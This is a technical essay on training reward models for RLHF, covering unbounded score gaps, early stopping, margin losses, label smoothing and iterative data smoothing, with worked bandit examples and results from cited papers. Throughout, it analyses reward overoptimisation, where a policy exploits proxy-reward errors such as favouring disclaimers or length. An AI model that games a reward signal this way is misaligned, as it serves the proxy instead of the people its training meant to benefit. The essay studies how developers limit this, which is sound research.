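Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when the score gap is infinite, the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. They trace the problem to the log-odds, which grow steeply near certainty. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the score gap as raising it from 50% to 91%.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) proves a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair, the implied score gaps grow without bound for every β. A larger β can slow this growth but cannot change where training ends. Some of the optimal policies give nearly all their probability to responses absent from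 the training data.

Real reward models produce finite gaps, but these can do the same damage. Suppose a policy starts by choosing each arm a third of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.333. The fitted scores correctly place arm 1 one point above arm 2, but wrongly place arm 3 above arm 1. If arm 3 leads by 0.5, the best choice of β raises the true reward only to 0.346. If it leads by 1 or more, every finite β lowers the true reward below 0.333. With the true scores, the reward could approach 1.

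Fully minimising the Bradley–Terry loss inflates score gaps most where there is the least data. Rescaling the scores would not correct this, because it changes every gap by the same factor. Optimising against the reward model favours outputs whose scores these errors raise.

Keeping the gaps finite is therefore not enough. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that its regularised loss has a unique finite optimum for each pair, and concludes that this is guaranteed to prevent reward-model overoptimisation. The theorem rules out infinite gaps, but in the bandit a wrong gap of 1 is enough to make every β harmful.

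### Stopping after one epoch

Developers usually stop training long before the gaps become extreme, commonly after one epoch (a single pass through the data). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that its reward model performed similarly when the learning rate changed by up to 50%, but quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs.

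During the first pass through the data, each label is new to the model, so its updates follow, on average, the expected loss over new comparisons and annotators. Wherever people disagree, that loss is lowest at a finite gap. From the second pass on, the updates follow the loss on the labels already collected, and for a comparison with only one label, that loss is minimised by an infinite gap. Stopping after one pass also limits how often any one label can widen the gap.

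Stopping early can help in the bandit. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if all arms start with equal scores, one gradient step on the full dataset makes each arm's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 but loses its only comparison with arm 3. Wins minus losses are then 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3, so arm 1 ranks first despite the wrong label. If training continues on the average loss with a step size of 1, the gap between arms 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its correct value after about ten steps. Arm 3 doesn't overtake arm 1 until roughly step 600, so there are hundreds of steps in which to stop.

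However, net wins are a crude measure of quality. An arm that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has a net total of 100, so it would outrank an arm that wins 9 of 10 and has a net total of 8. Early stopping protects against bad arms that are rarely compared partly because it holds back rarely compared arms in general, including good ones.

Training curves from real reward models fit this account fairly well. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used 170,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a tenth held out for validation. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons stopped improving after the first epoch. By about 10,000 steps, or roughly two epochs, most predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The average score also rose, but that means little because the loss does not determine the overall level of the scores.

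One epoch is a reasonable default for training a reward model, but some models can train for longer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that more than one epoch drastically raised validation loss and lowered accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used one epoch when training all the parameters, but two with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch. *RewardBench 2* trained eight of its 18 best models for two epochs, and the extra epoch did not inherently harm the policies trained on them. The safe amount of training seems to depend on how easily the model can memorise individual labels.

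Rising validation loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting worse. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier trained for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those that remained. A reward model could similarly get better at ranking responses while its loss rises, so the fall in benchmark accuracy in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is stronger evidence of harm than the rise in loss.

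Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF often works better than its theory suggests because developers leave reward models underfitted, which keeps score gaps finite. But early stopping doesn't remove overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues chose the reward-model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and the policy still overoptimised it within a few thousand PPO steps.

### What changes when responses share features

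Neural reward models usually compute a response's score as r = w · h + b, where h is a vector representing the prompt and response, and the weights w and constant b are the same for every response. Labels on similar responses therefore affect the same weights, so disagreements among those labels can keep score gaps finite, much as disagreements among repeated labels on one pair would.

Sun and colleagues prove that this sharing can make up for sparse comparisons. If the true preferences vary smoothly with the representation, and training gets close enough to the best fit, a suitable network's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow. Their measure of error caps the penalty for confident mistakes, which could otherwise be infinite. It also averages over the kinds of comparison in the training data, so a small average error does not guarantee accurate scores for the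 unusual responses that a policy may find.

The bandit problem can reappear with features. Suppose the representations are fixed and only one training comparison has a response with a legal disclaimer and one without, and the response with the disclaimer wins. Raising the weight on the disclaimer feature always lowers the loss on that comparison without affecting the others, so the weight has no finite optimum. This could do more harm than a wrong score for one arm, because a policy can add the disclaimer to any response. If disclaimers also appeared on the losing side of other pairs, the weight could settle at a finite value.

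Soudry and colleagues' theory applies when the representations are fixed and some w ranks every training pair as labelled. Under plain gradient descent, the length of w then grows like the logarithm of training time, while its direction slowly converges. Late in training, the gaps therefore grow by nearly the same factor, which is close to a harmless change of scale. The direction of w does the lasting damage, because it ranks every mislabelled pair the wrong way. Large reward models have enough parameters to come close to this case, but their representations also change during training, and the Adam optimiser can converge to a different direction.

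Before training reaches that stage, the gaps grow at different rates. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the size of the loss gradient with respect to w is the prediction error, σ(−g), multiplied by the distance between the two representations, ‖h_w − h_l‖. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound of the same form under a smoothness assumption. A gradient step on w alone raises the gap in proportion to the square of the distance, so with equal prediction errors, a pair whose representations are four times as far apart gains 16 times as much.

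The representations of a refusal and a harmful answer are usually far apart, while those of a correct program and a copy with one bug can be very close. Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs with similar score gaps, gradients were larger when the representations were further apart. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients. Training can therefore widen score gaps for easy distinctions while neglecting subtle ones.

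Their correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance and multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 80,000 comparisons, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% on reasoning pairs and from 72.3% to 73.6% on average, though it fell slightly in some categories. In best-of-n tests on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 402 and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, NormBT consistently gave higher gold scores than the ordinary loss, so it must have changed the ranking and not just the scale. But the tests covered only one base model and one training dataset, and higher gold scores do not show that gold reward falls any less after its peak.

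Zhu and colleagues looked for the bandit's pattern in neural reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, and PPO then overoptimised the resulting rewards. Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions. When PPO used reward models trained this way, gold reward kept rising throughout the runs. This is consistent with the bandit account, but it does not show that rare comparisons are the cause, because the method also changes the labels on common comparisons.

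Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in preference data may contribute alongside random label errors. When the bias is consistent, such as the preference for length that Gao and colleagues described, thousands of comparisons reinforce the same error, so neither more labels of the same kind nor stopping after one epoch would correct it.

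## Margin terms in the training loss

A comparison label records which response won but not by how much. Under the ordinary loss, a narrow win and an overwhelming one push the scores apart in the same way. Many developers have tried to restore the difference with a margin term, usually by subtracting a number m from the score gap inside the loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l − m).

They choose m in several ways, and some put the extra information in a weight instead.

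- A constant margin is the same for every pair.
- A rating-based margin depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner.
- An adaptive margin comes from a model's own scores or probabilities, so it needs no extra annotation.
- A weight w multiplies the whole loss for a pair, giving −w log σ(r_w − r_l). It can come from ratings or from the model's confidence.

(Ratings can also become target probabilities, which is a kind of label smoothing.)

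### A margin raises the gap but does not cap it

It is easy to mistake m for the gap that training will produce. But when the gap equals m, the loss is still log 2 ≈ 0.69 and its gradient still has half its maximum size, so training keeps widening the gap. A pair with a single label still has no finite best gap. At a gap of 5, the upward push is 0.007 without a margin, 0.018 with m = 1 and 0.12 with m = 3. (A hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), does stop pushing at m.)

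When annotators disagree, a margin raises the finite gap at which training settles. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the developer applies m = 1 to whichever response wins. With g for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

−0.75 log σ(g − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−g − 1).

The derivative is zero when e^g = e + √(e² + 3) ≈ 5.94, so g ≈ 1.78 instead of the correct 1.10. A gap of 1.78 implies that 86% of annotators prefer A. The same calculation gives the other entries below, with the implied preference in brackets.

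| Annotators who prefer A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 55% | 0.20 (55%) | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

A margin widens small score gaps proportionally more than large ones. Without a margin, the gap for a 55% preference is 18% as large as the gap for a 75% preference, but with m = 3 it is 42% as large. Dividing all the scores by one number cannot undo this, so a KL-regularised policy will give weak preferences more relative influence than it would without the margin.

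The larger gaps are also not additive. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. With m = 1, the gaps that minimize the loss for A–B, B–C and A–C are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10, but the first two sum to 3.56. No set of three scores can produce all three gaps, so the trained scores can only approximate them.

For a single pair, a constant margin never changes which response scores higher, because the score gap that minimises the loss has the same sign as the majority preference. So if a margin improves best-of-n, it must do so by changing how the network generalises from limited data or how it balances errors across pairs.

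Unlike a margin, a weight shared by every vote on a pair leaves the best gap at 1.10. If the 75% who prefer A call it much better (w = 3) and the 25% who prefer B call it only slightly better (w = 1), the weighted odds rise from 3 to 9 and the gap doubles to 2.20. The two methods have nearly the same effect when the gap g is far above the margin m, because −log σ(g − m) is then close to e^m · e^(−g), so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20.

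### The Llama 2 ablation

Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models with a margin based on annotators' ratings. Annotators picked the better of two responses and then rated how much better it was (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin and with two margin schedules, and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

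| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin (%) | Accuracy, small margin (%) | Accuracy, large margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

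Accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 points with the small margin and 1.6 with the large one. Tripling the margin thus added only 0.3 points on those pairs, and it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the closest ones. The average gains are small. If all 14 weekly batches of annotation contributed 1,000 test comparisons each, the standard error of each average would be about 0.4 points. Comparing the models on the same pairs reduces the noise, but the difference between 63.0 and 62.9 is still too small to be meaningful.

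The margin more visibly affected the distribution of scores, pushing them towards the extremes and splitting them into two peaks, especially with the large schedule. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to this change and suggested future work on calibration. They whitened the scores before PPO, which removes a uniform increase in scale but leaves the two peaks.

The ablation measured only pairwise accuracy, so it does not show whether the two peaks harmed a policy. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but their annotation data give a reason to doubt this. As the chat models improved, annotators rated far more pairs as negligibly different and fewer as significantly different. A reward model used late in training must therefore mostly compare similar responses, where the large margin did worst.

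Meta later dropped the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew, but gives no figures. The benefit may also have shrunk because Meta had begun training only on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better" or "better". Under the Llama 2 schedules, those pairs would have had margins of 1 and 2/3, or 3 and 2, so the margin would have been much closer to a constant.

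The team also used different optimisers. It used the reward model to keep the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled responses, then trained the policy with DPO on the annotators' comparisons. Neither step depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, so a margin could help or harm these policies only by changing how the reward model ranks responses. The removal of the margin is therefore not evidence for or against the PPO warning.

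### Skywork's comparison of eight losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with each of eight losses, several of them designed to widen score gaps. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gave the highest average accuracy on RewardBench, 93.8%. A hinge loss gave 93.3%, and a loss that penalises the squared difference between the score gap and a fixed margin m gave 92.3%.

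This is weak evidence against subtractive margins, because −log σ(gap − m) was not among the eight. The hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches m, and the squared loss shrinks larger gaps back toward m.

The comparison does include a form of weighting, focal loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by (1 − σ(gap))^γ. This reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence. Focal loss scored 93.6% on the benchmark, almost the same as the ordinary loss. When annotators disagree, it can reduce the gap, although Liu and colleagues group it with losses that increase the gap. For example, if annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10 with the ordinary loss but 0.62 with focal loss at γ = 1, which implies a preference of 65%.

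The five best losses scored within half a point of one another. Removing training pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench raised the Bradley–Terry model's score by the same amount, from 93.8% to 94.3%. The Bradley–Terry loss beat focal loss overall because it did better on ordinary chat, where it scored 95.8% against 94.3%. Focal loss was slightly ahead on difficult chat and on reasoning. The experiment measured only accuracy, so its results are no reason to expect any of the leading losses to produce a more or less exploitable reward model than the others.

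### Margins from a model's own judgement

Many preference datasets lack ratings of preference strength, which cost money to collect. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* instead estimates preference strength by training ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. The margin for each pair is the average of the ten score gaps.

This average contains information about the labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest gaps. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, so the ten models together disagreed with the label. A negative margin lowers the loss on a pair. For one pair with an average of −5.86, it would cut the initial push from 0.5 to 0.003, almost removing the pair from training.

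The margin improved validation accuracy but did not stop overfitting. With or without it, accuracy on the original validation set peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. The researchers also ran PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, the policy's KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically under both the ordinary reward model and the one trained with only the margin. It rose steadily when the researchers used the margin and also flipped or softened the labels that conflicted with the ten models' predictions.

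GPT-4 judged that all the modified reward models, including the one with only a margin, produced better policies than the ordinary one on harmful prompts. The improvement was smaller on helpful prompts. These comparisons measure policy quality, not how gold reward changes as optimisation increases. The rapid drift may also reflect larger scores rather than a worse reward model.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, first tried margins based on GPT-4's ratings of preference strength. Accuracy on a standard test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. They then replaced the ratings with a simpler rule. If a pair's gap is below the average for its training batch, that average becomes its margin; otherwise, the pair has no margin.

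This rule has the opposite effect on suspected label errors. Suppose the batch average is 2 and the model correctly ranks a mislabelled pair, so its gap relative to the label is −1. The margin raises the push towards the wrong label from 0.73 to 0.95. Averaging ten reward models would probably give the same pair a negative margin and reduce the push.

Even so, accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets that Qin and colleagues tested. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for a 410-million-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.15 to 0.72 points.

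They also tested best-of-n with up to 256 samples. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at n = 64 for the smallest reward model and at n = 8 for the largest, then levelled off or fell slightly. This tests response quality under increasing optimisation, but the paper does not clearly state which responses the selected ones were compared with. A decline against a fixed baseline would suggest overoptimisation, while a decline against responses chosen by an ordinary reward model from the same number of samples would mean only that the margin's advantage shrank.

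### Act-Adaptive Margin and APLOT

Two methods from 2025 compute the margin during training. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Act-Adaptive Margin, designed for reward models that judge how well a language model plays a fictional character. The reward model can still predict text, and a small additional loss keeps those predictions from deteriorating. The margin is the log-probability the reward model assigns to the winning response minus the log-probability it assigns to the losing one, so the margin is negative when the losing response is more probable.

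The margin and the additional loss together raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 68.6% on consistency with a character's background, and from 55.1% to 66.4% on how engaging the character was. The gains were large partly because the baseline was weak. Fang and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 expert comparisons for each quality, and their ordinary reward models agreed with people only 51–52% of the time on unfamiliar characters.

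The margin also improved the trained policy. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 3.25 on a role-playing benchmark before DPO, 3.58 after DPO with rewards from the model trained with the margin, and 3.26 with rewards from the model trained without it. The policies were compared at only one level of training, so this result does not show whether the improvement would survive stronger optimisation.

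*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest margins to pairs the model finds hard, which are those whose responses have similar meanings and close scores. It compares every winner in a training batch with every loser and assigns each comparison a cost, which rises with similarity in meaning and falls as the winner's lead in score grows. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, then selects the costs that make up each pair's margin.

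Most of these comparisons involve answers to different prompts, so an arbitrary offset in the scores for one prompt can change the margins for others.

A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons reached 68.8% accuracy on the main test set with the ordinary loss, 69.6% with a constant margin of 1, and 73.8% with APLOT. APLOT's advantage was much smaller with more data and a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter APLOT model, trained from scratch on the Skywork data, scored 92.1% on RewardBench and 71.7% on the harder RM-Bench. Skywork's model of the same size, which used the ordinary loss, scored 92.5% and 70.1%.

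Li and colleagues also measured gold reward under increasing optimisation, which makes theirs the most direct test of exploitability among these studies. They trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on 40,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-n on 300 prompts, with n up to 405. The gold score rose throughout with APLOT. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it levelled off or declined beyond a KL divergence of 2, or about 19 samples, for several of the alternatives, which included the ordinary loss, a constant margin and label smoothing.

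The experiment used best-of-n sampling, so a change of score scale cannot explain the result. But the gold model was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies. If that collection favours long or confident answers, the proxy and gold scores could rise together while real quality falls.

PPO training with an APLOT reward model gave an average score of 58.6 across nine benchmarks, compared with 56.9 with Skywork's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, and it covers only one endpoint for each reward model.

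The formulas in three of these papers leave the size of the adaptive margin unclear. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* places the margin outside log σ, where it would have no effect on the gradient. APLOT's formula keeps every margin below 1 divided by the batch size, or under 0.016 for a batch of 64. The formula in *ChARM* sums log-probabilities over tokens, so ten extra tokens in the losing response, at 2 nats each, would raise the margin by 20. The code may well differ from the notation, but anyone reusing these methods would do well to check the margins it produces.

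### Real differences in strength or sharper errors

Margins are meant to teach the reward model which preferences are strong, and ratings do contain that information. Even without a margin, the Llama 2 reward model agreed with annotators on 79.1% of the clearest pairs but only 54.5% of the closest. However, the methods assign their margins in conflicting ways, so this information isn't necessarily why margins improve accuracy.

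| Study | Pairs with the largest margins | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues | Those that annotators rated as clear wins | Pairwise accuracy only |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Those that ten reward models separated widely | Accuracy and policy quality |
| Qin and colleagues | Those with gaps below the batch average | Accuracy and best-of-n win rate |
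| Fang and colleagues | Those where the model found the winner more natural | Accuracy and policy quality |
| Li and colleagues | Those with similar responses and close scores | Accuracy, policy quality and gold reward under best-of-n |

If accuracy rises whether the largest margins go to clear pairs or close ones, part of the benefit may come from something other than how the margins are assigned, such as faster learning. At a score gap of zero, a margin of 3 nearly doubles the gradient, from 0.5 to 0.95, which could help a model that sees each comparison only once or twice. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, APLOT passed 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch, while the ordinary loss had not reached it after a full epoch. A direct test would be to shuffle the rating-based margins among the pairs. If accuracy improved just as much, the ratings would not be the reason.

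Faster learning could also explain why larger models and datasets show smaller gains, but in one test the gain grew with more data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a margin raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's overall score on a role-playing test from 63.5 to 64.2. With an equal amount of general data added, the margin raised the score from 66.3 to 67.9. The test used fixed sets of answers, so it involved no policy training.

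The argument against margins is that they also enlarge the gaps on wrong labels. Whether this makes matters worse depends on which labels have the larger margins. In Zhu and colleagues' three-armed bandit, a worthless arm wins its only comparison by luck and overtakes the best arm after about 600 training steps. If that label had a margin of 3 and the others had none, the worthless arm would overtake after about 350 steps. A margin of 1 on every label would delay this to about 690 steps, because the correct gap between the other two arms would grow too.

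Random labeling mistakes may do little damage under a rating-based margin, because they should be concentrated among pairs with small margins. Touvron and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different. Li and colleagues also found no general harm from a constant margin when 20% of labels were randomly corrupted. Average accuracy over three test sets was 74.0% with the margin and 72.4% with the ordinary loss, though the margin lowered accuracy on one of the three.

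Consistent bias is a more serious problem. If annotators reliably rate longer answers as significantly better, a rating-based margin has the strongest effect on the pairs that teach the reward model to favour length. Averaging ten reward models would not help, because all ten would learn the same bias and produce a large margin for those pairs. Held-out accuracy, which makes up most of the evidence for margins, would not reveal the problem either, since the same annotators labelled the test set.

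Existing experiments show that margins can raise pairwise accuracy, usually by a point or less for larger models, and that the rating-based version makes scores more extreme. They cannot show whether a rating-based margin makes a reward model more exploitable. Testing that would require two reward models that differ only in the margin, a gold standard that does not share their training data, and curves for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning at matched KL divergence. Until then, a developer who adds a margin should at least choose β again, because raising a pair's gap from 1.10 to 1.78 has the same effect on that pair as cutting β by 38%.

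## Label smoothing, soft labels and ties

With a margin term, the score gap for a pair with a single label still has no upper limit. Label smoothing provides one. The ordinary loss treats each recorded choice as certain, with a target probability of 1 for the winner. Smoothing lowers this target to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05, and gives the remaining ε to the loser. The loss for a pair with score gap g becomes

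−(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

The derivative of the label-smoothed loss with respect to the reward gap g is σ(g) − (1 − ε), which is zero at g = log((1 − ε)/ε). The loss on a single label is therefore lowest at a gap of 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) rewrite this loss as −log σ(g) + εg, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of ε for each unit of gap. Smoothing thus subtracts the same ε from the upward push on every pair. At a gap of 5, the ordinary loss still pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.007, while the smoothed loss with ε = 0.05 pushes it down with a strength of 0.043.

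### Large gaps shrink most

When annotators disagree, smoothing also lowers the gap that training converges to. If a share p of them prefers response A, the average target becomes p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and the gap that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of that target.

| Annotators who prefer A | Best gap, ordinary loss | Best gap, ε = 0.05 | Best gap, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
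| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.94 | 2.20 |

At ε = 0.1, the score gap for a 55% preference shrinks to 80% of its original size, while the gap for a 99% preference shrinks to 46%. Because the gaps shrink by different factors, changing β cannot undo the effect, and a KL-regularised policy gives strong preferences less relative influence than it would without smoothing. The scores also understate real agreement, with a 90% preference coming out as 82%.

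Label smoothing never changes which of two responses has the higher optimal score. Like a margin, however, it sets target score gaps that no scores can match exactly. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the optimal gaps are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.52, but the first two would put A 1.69 above C. The network's scores therefore have to miss at least one target, which can change how it ranks other responses.

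The limit of 2.20 applies only to pairs that annotators compared. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E, once each. The loss is lowest when the gap in each of these four pairs is 2.20, so A scores 8.79 above E, which implies a preference of 99.98%. If A also beat E once, minimizing the total loss would reduce their gap to 5.63, still far above 2.20.

Typical preference data contain few such chains, because each response appears in only one pair, but shared features have a similar effect. If one extra unit of a feature raised a response's score by 2.20 points in training, a linear reward head adds 11 points for five extra units. A policy optimized for high scores can produce responses with more of the feature than any in the training data, and smoothing does not limit their scores.

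### Uniform smoothing in practice

GRAM is a generative reward model that takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter A or B for the better one. The score of a response is the probability that it beats a reference response, averaged over both orders of presentation. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the long chains of gaps described above cannot build up. The model first learns to generate pairs of responses from unlabelled data, then trains on preference labels smoothed with ε = 0.1.

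Removing smoothing from the 3-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.4% on comparisons like those in the training data, and from 83.6% to 82.1% on RewardBench. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the best ε was about 0.01 on comparisons like the training data and 0.1 on RewardBench, and values above 0.1 lowered accuracy on both.

The benefit was smaller without the first training stage. For an ordinary generative reward model with 8 billion parameters, a standard form of label smoothing raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7%, but lowered its accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 80.3% to 79.5%.

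Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against these ordinary generative models. Before PPO, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a baseline system's 4.56% of the time. After PPO, it preferred them 6.75% of the time without smoothing and 8.82% with it. They standardised the scores with a running mean and standard deviation, so a difference in score scale is unlikely to explain the gain from smoothing. But if they used the benchmark's usual 805 prompts, that gain is only about 17 answers, and the comparison covers one checkpoint per policy.

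In their best-of-n experiment, gold scores for the baseline reward models fell once the KL divergence exceeded 3, or about 54 samples per prompt. GRAM largely avoided this decline in tests with up to 244 samples. GRAM differs from the baselines in its first training stage as well as in smoothing, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of smoothing alone.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports a more specific benefit of soft labels, in reward models trained on only the tenth of the pairs that ten earlier models had separated most widely. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss from collapsing and clearly improved performance on validation data. An adaptive margin helped little alone but worked well with soft labels. One possible reason is that, with a margin m inside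 both terms of the smoothed loss, the score gap that minimizes the loss is m + log((1 − ε)/ε), which is finite but still larger for stronger preferences.

The researchers' PPO runs with softened labels also used the margin, so their steadier training cannot be attributed to smoothing alone.

Label smoothing was still in use in July 2026. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained their reward models with ε = 0.05 and a small penalty that keeps the average score near zero. The study is about using lie detectors to decide which responses need expert labelling, and smoothing was a routine part of its training recipe.

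### Soft labels from ratings

Uniform smoothing applies the same ε to a single vote as to a well-supported preference. In the three-armed bandit, where a worthless arm wins its only comparison with the best arm, ε = 0.1 reduces the worthless arm's lead from infinity to 2.20. The best arm's lead over the other worthless arm, based on a 73% majority in a thousand comparisons, falls to 0.78. A policy that starts by choosing each arm equally often still loses true reward at every finite β. No other ε below 0.5 helps, because a single vote always produces a larger gap than a 73% majority.

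In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) give each pair its own target probability, σ(γm), where m is the winner's rating minus the loser's and γ is a constant they tune for validation accuracy. In their illustration, a difference of 9 points on a ten-point scale gives a target of 0.95, and a difference of 3 points gives 0.7. The loss is lowest at reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.85, respectively.

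A rating-based margin keeps pushing clear pairs apart, whereas MMPO's optimal gap is exactly γm. When every response has its own rating, setting each score to γ times its rating meets all the targets at once. With ratings from 1 to 10, these scores would span at most 9γ, however long the chain of comparisons. This limit does not apply to responses without ratings, including new ones that a policy generates.

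Kim and colleagues used MMPO to train reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for the smaller model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the larger, although the larger model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%. They then ran best-of-n on MT-bench, a set of 160 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

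| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, ordinary loss | 5.147 | 5.186 | 5.163 |
| 2 billion, MMPO | 5.066 | 5.106 | 5.278 |
| 7 billion, ordinary loss | 7.353 | 7.403 | 7.403 |
| 7 billion, MMPO | 7.347 | 7.425 | 7.447 |

With MMPO, the grades kept rising up to n = 256, while with the ordinary loss they stopped rising after n = 64. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness to overoptimisation. The pattern supports this, but the differences are tiny. If grades for individual questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than any difference between the two losses in the table.

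Their other tests used DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, MMPO raised the MT-bench grade from 7.40 under ordinary DPO to 7.53, while uniform smoothing lowered it to 7.12 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. MMPO also reduced the expected calibration error of the policy's implied preferences from 0.198 to 0.097. During the third epoch, the implied score gaps under ordinary DPO grew sharply and the grade fell, while under MMPO the gaps stayed moderate and the grade rose.

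### Iterative data smoothing

Ratings are not the only source of soft labels. In iterative data smoothing, Zhu and colleagues take them from the reward model during training. Every label starts at 1 for the winner, and each epoch has two steps:

1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the current labels.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction. With a label rate λ, the new label is (1 − λ) times the old label plus λ times the predicted probability.

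In Zhu and colleagues' language-model experiments, the rate λ, which they call β, was 0.7. If the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability after the first epoch, the label moves from 1 to 0.93. If it gives that choice only a 30% probability, the label drops to 0.51, which is almost a tie. If the prediction stays at 30%, the next update lowers the label to 0.36, so it now favors the other response.

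The method relies on the scores of often-compared responses moving faster than the labels. In the three-armed bandit, suppose the step size is 1 on the average loss, the label rate is 0.01, and the worthless third arm wins its only comparison. The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 bring the gap between their scores close to its correct value within about ten steps, before the labels have changed much. Arm 3's single comparison has about a thousandth of the weight, so its label weakens before it can move the scores far. Training settles with arm 1 ahead of arm 2 by about 0.98 and ahead of arm 3 by about 0.40. Both leads should be 1, but arm 1 still ranks first despite the misleading label.

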